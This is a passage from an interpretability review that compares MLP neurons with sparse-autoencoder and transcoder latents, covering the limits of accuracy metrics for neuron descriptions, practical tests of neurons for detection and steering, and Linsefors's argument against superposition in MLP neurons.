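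The 95% accuracy against random text has a different weakness. Suppose a neuron fires only on mentions of Colorado but has the description "US states". If 2% of random passages mention a state, a test with 100 activating and 100 random passages gives 198 correct answers, or 99%. If the other 100 passages all mention states other than Colorado, the description is right only 50% of the time. High accuracy against random text therefore shows that a description names roughly the right subject, but not that it is precise.

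### Neurons and latents on the same task

Only a few studies compare neurons and dictionary latents on the same task, and their results are mixed. Neurons matched SAE latents on subject-verb agreement. In the greater-than circuit of GPT-2 small, a few transcoder latents did better than the same number of neurons. Transcoder latents were also far better at picking out the two-word phrases that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. Neurons may therefore be adequate for explaining a known behaviour but worse for searching for a specific concept. The model might represent a two-word phrase through several neurons together, in which case the latent is a convenient summary of them.

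Dictionaries may also partly rediscover the neurons. According to Africa's (2026) summary of Cammarata's essay, in *David Africa's Shortform*, SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise found many neuron-like latents in transcoders. But most latents from the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet had no close match among the neurons of earlier layers.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by their descriptions, top examples and outputs, without labelled training data. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is also the main weakness of SAEs at detection. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden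 behaviours in fine-tuned models. A developer can try neurons without first training a dictionary.

### What clean neurons would mean for superposition

Even if nearly every neuron represented a single feature, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes of polysemanticity, including the rotated features described earlier and nonlinear codes like the one with values 1, 2 and 3.

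Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model near its full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that the residual stream has much more to compress. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 MLP neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap.

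Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that the benefit would probably not make up for the work of correcting the resulting errors. The remaining argument comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more under superposition. The count could be too low if VPD missed components or merged them.

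If Linsefors is right, researchers could explain MLP layers through their neurons but would still need SAEs, or something similar, for the residual stream. Transcoders would lose much of their purpose, since they exist to replace the neurons.
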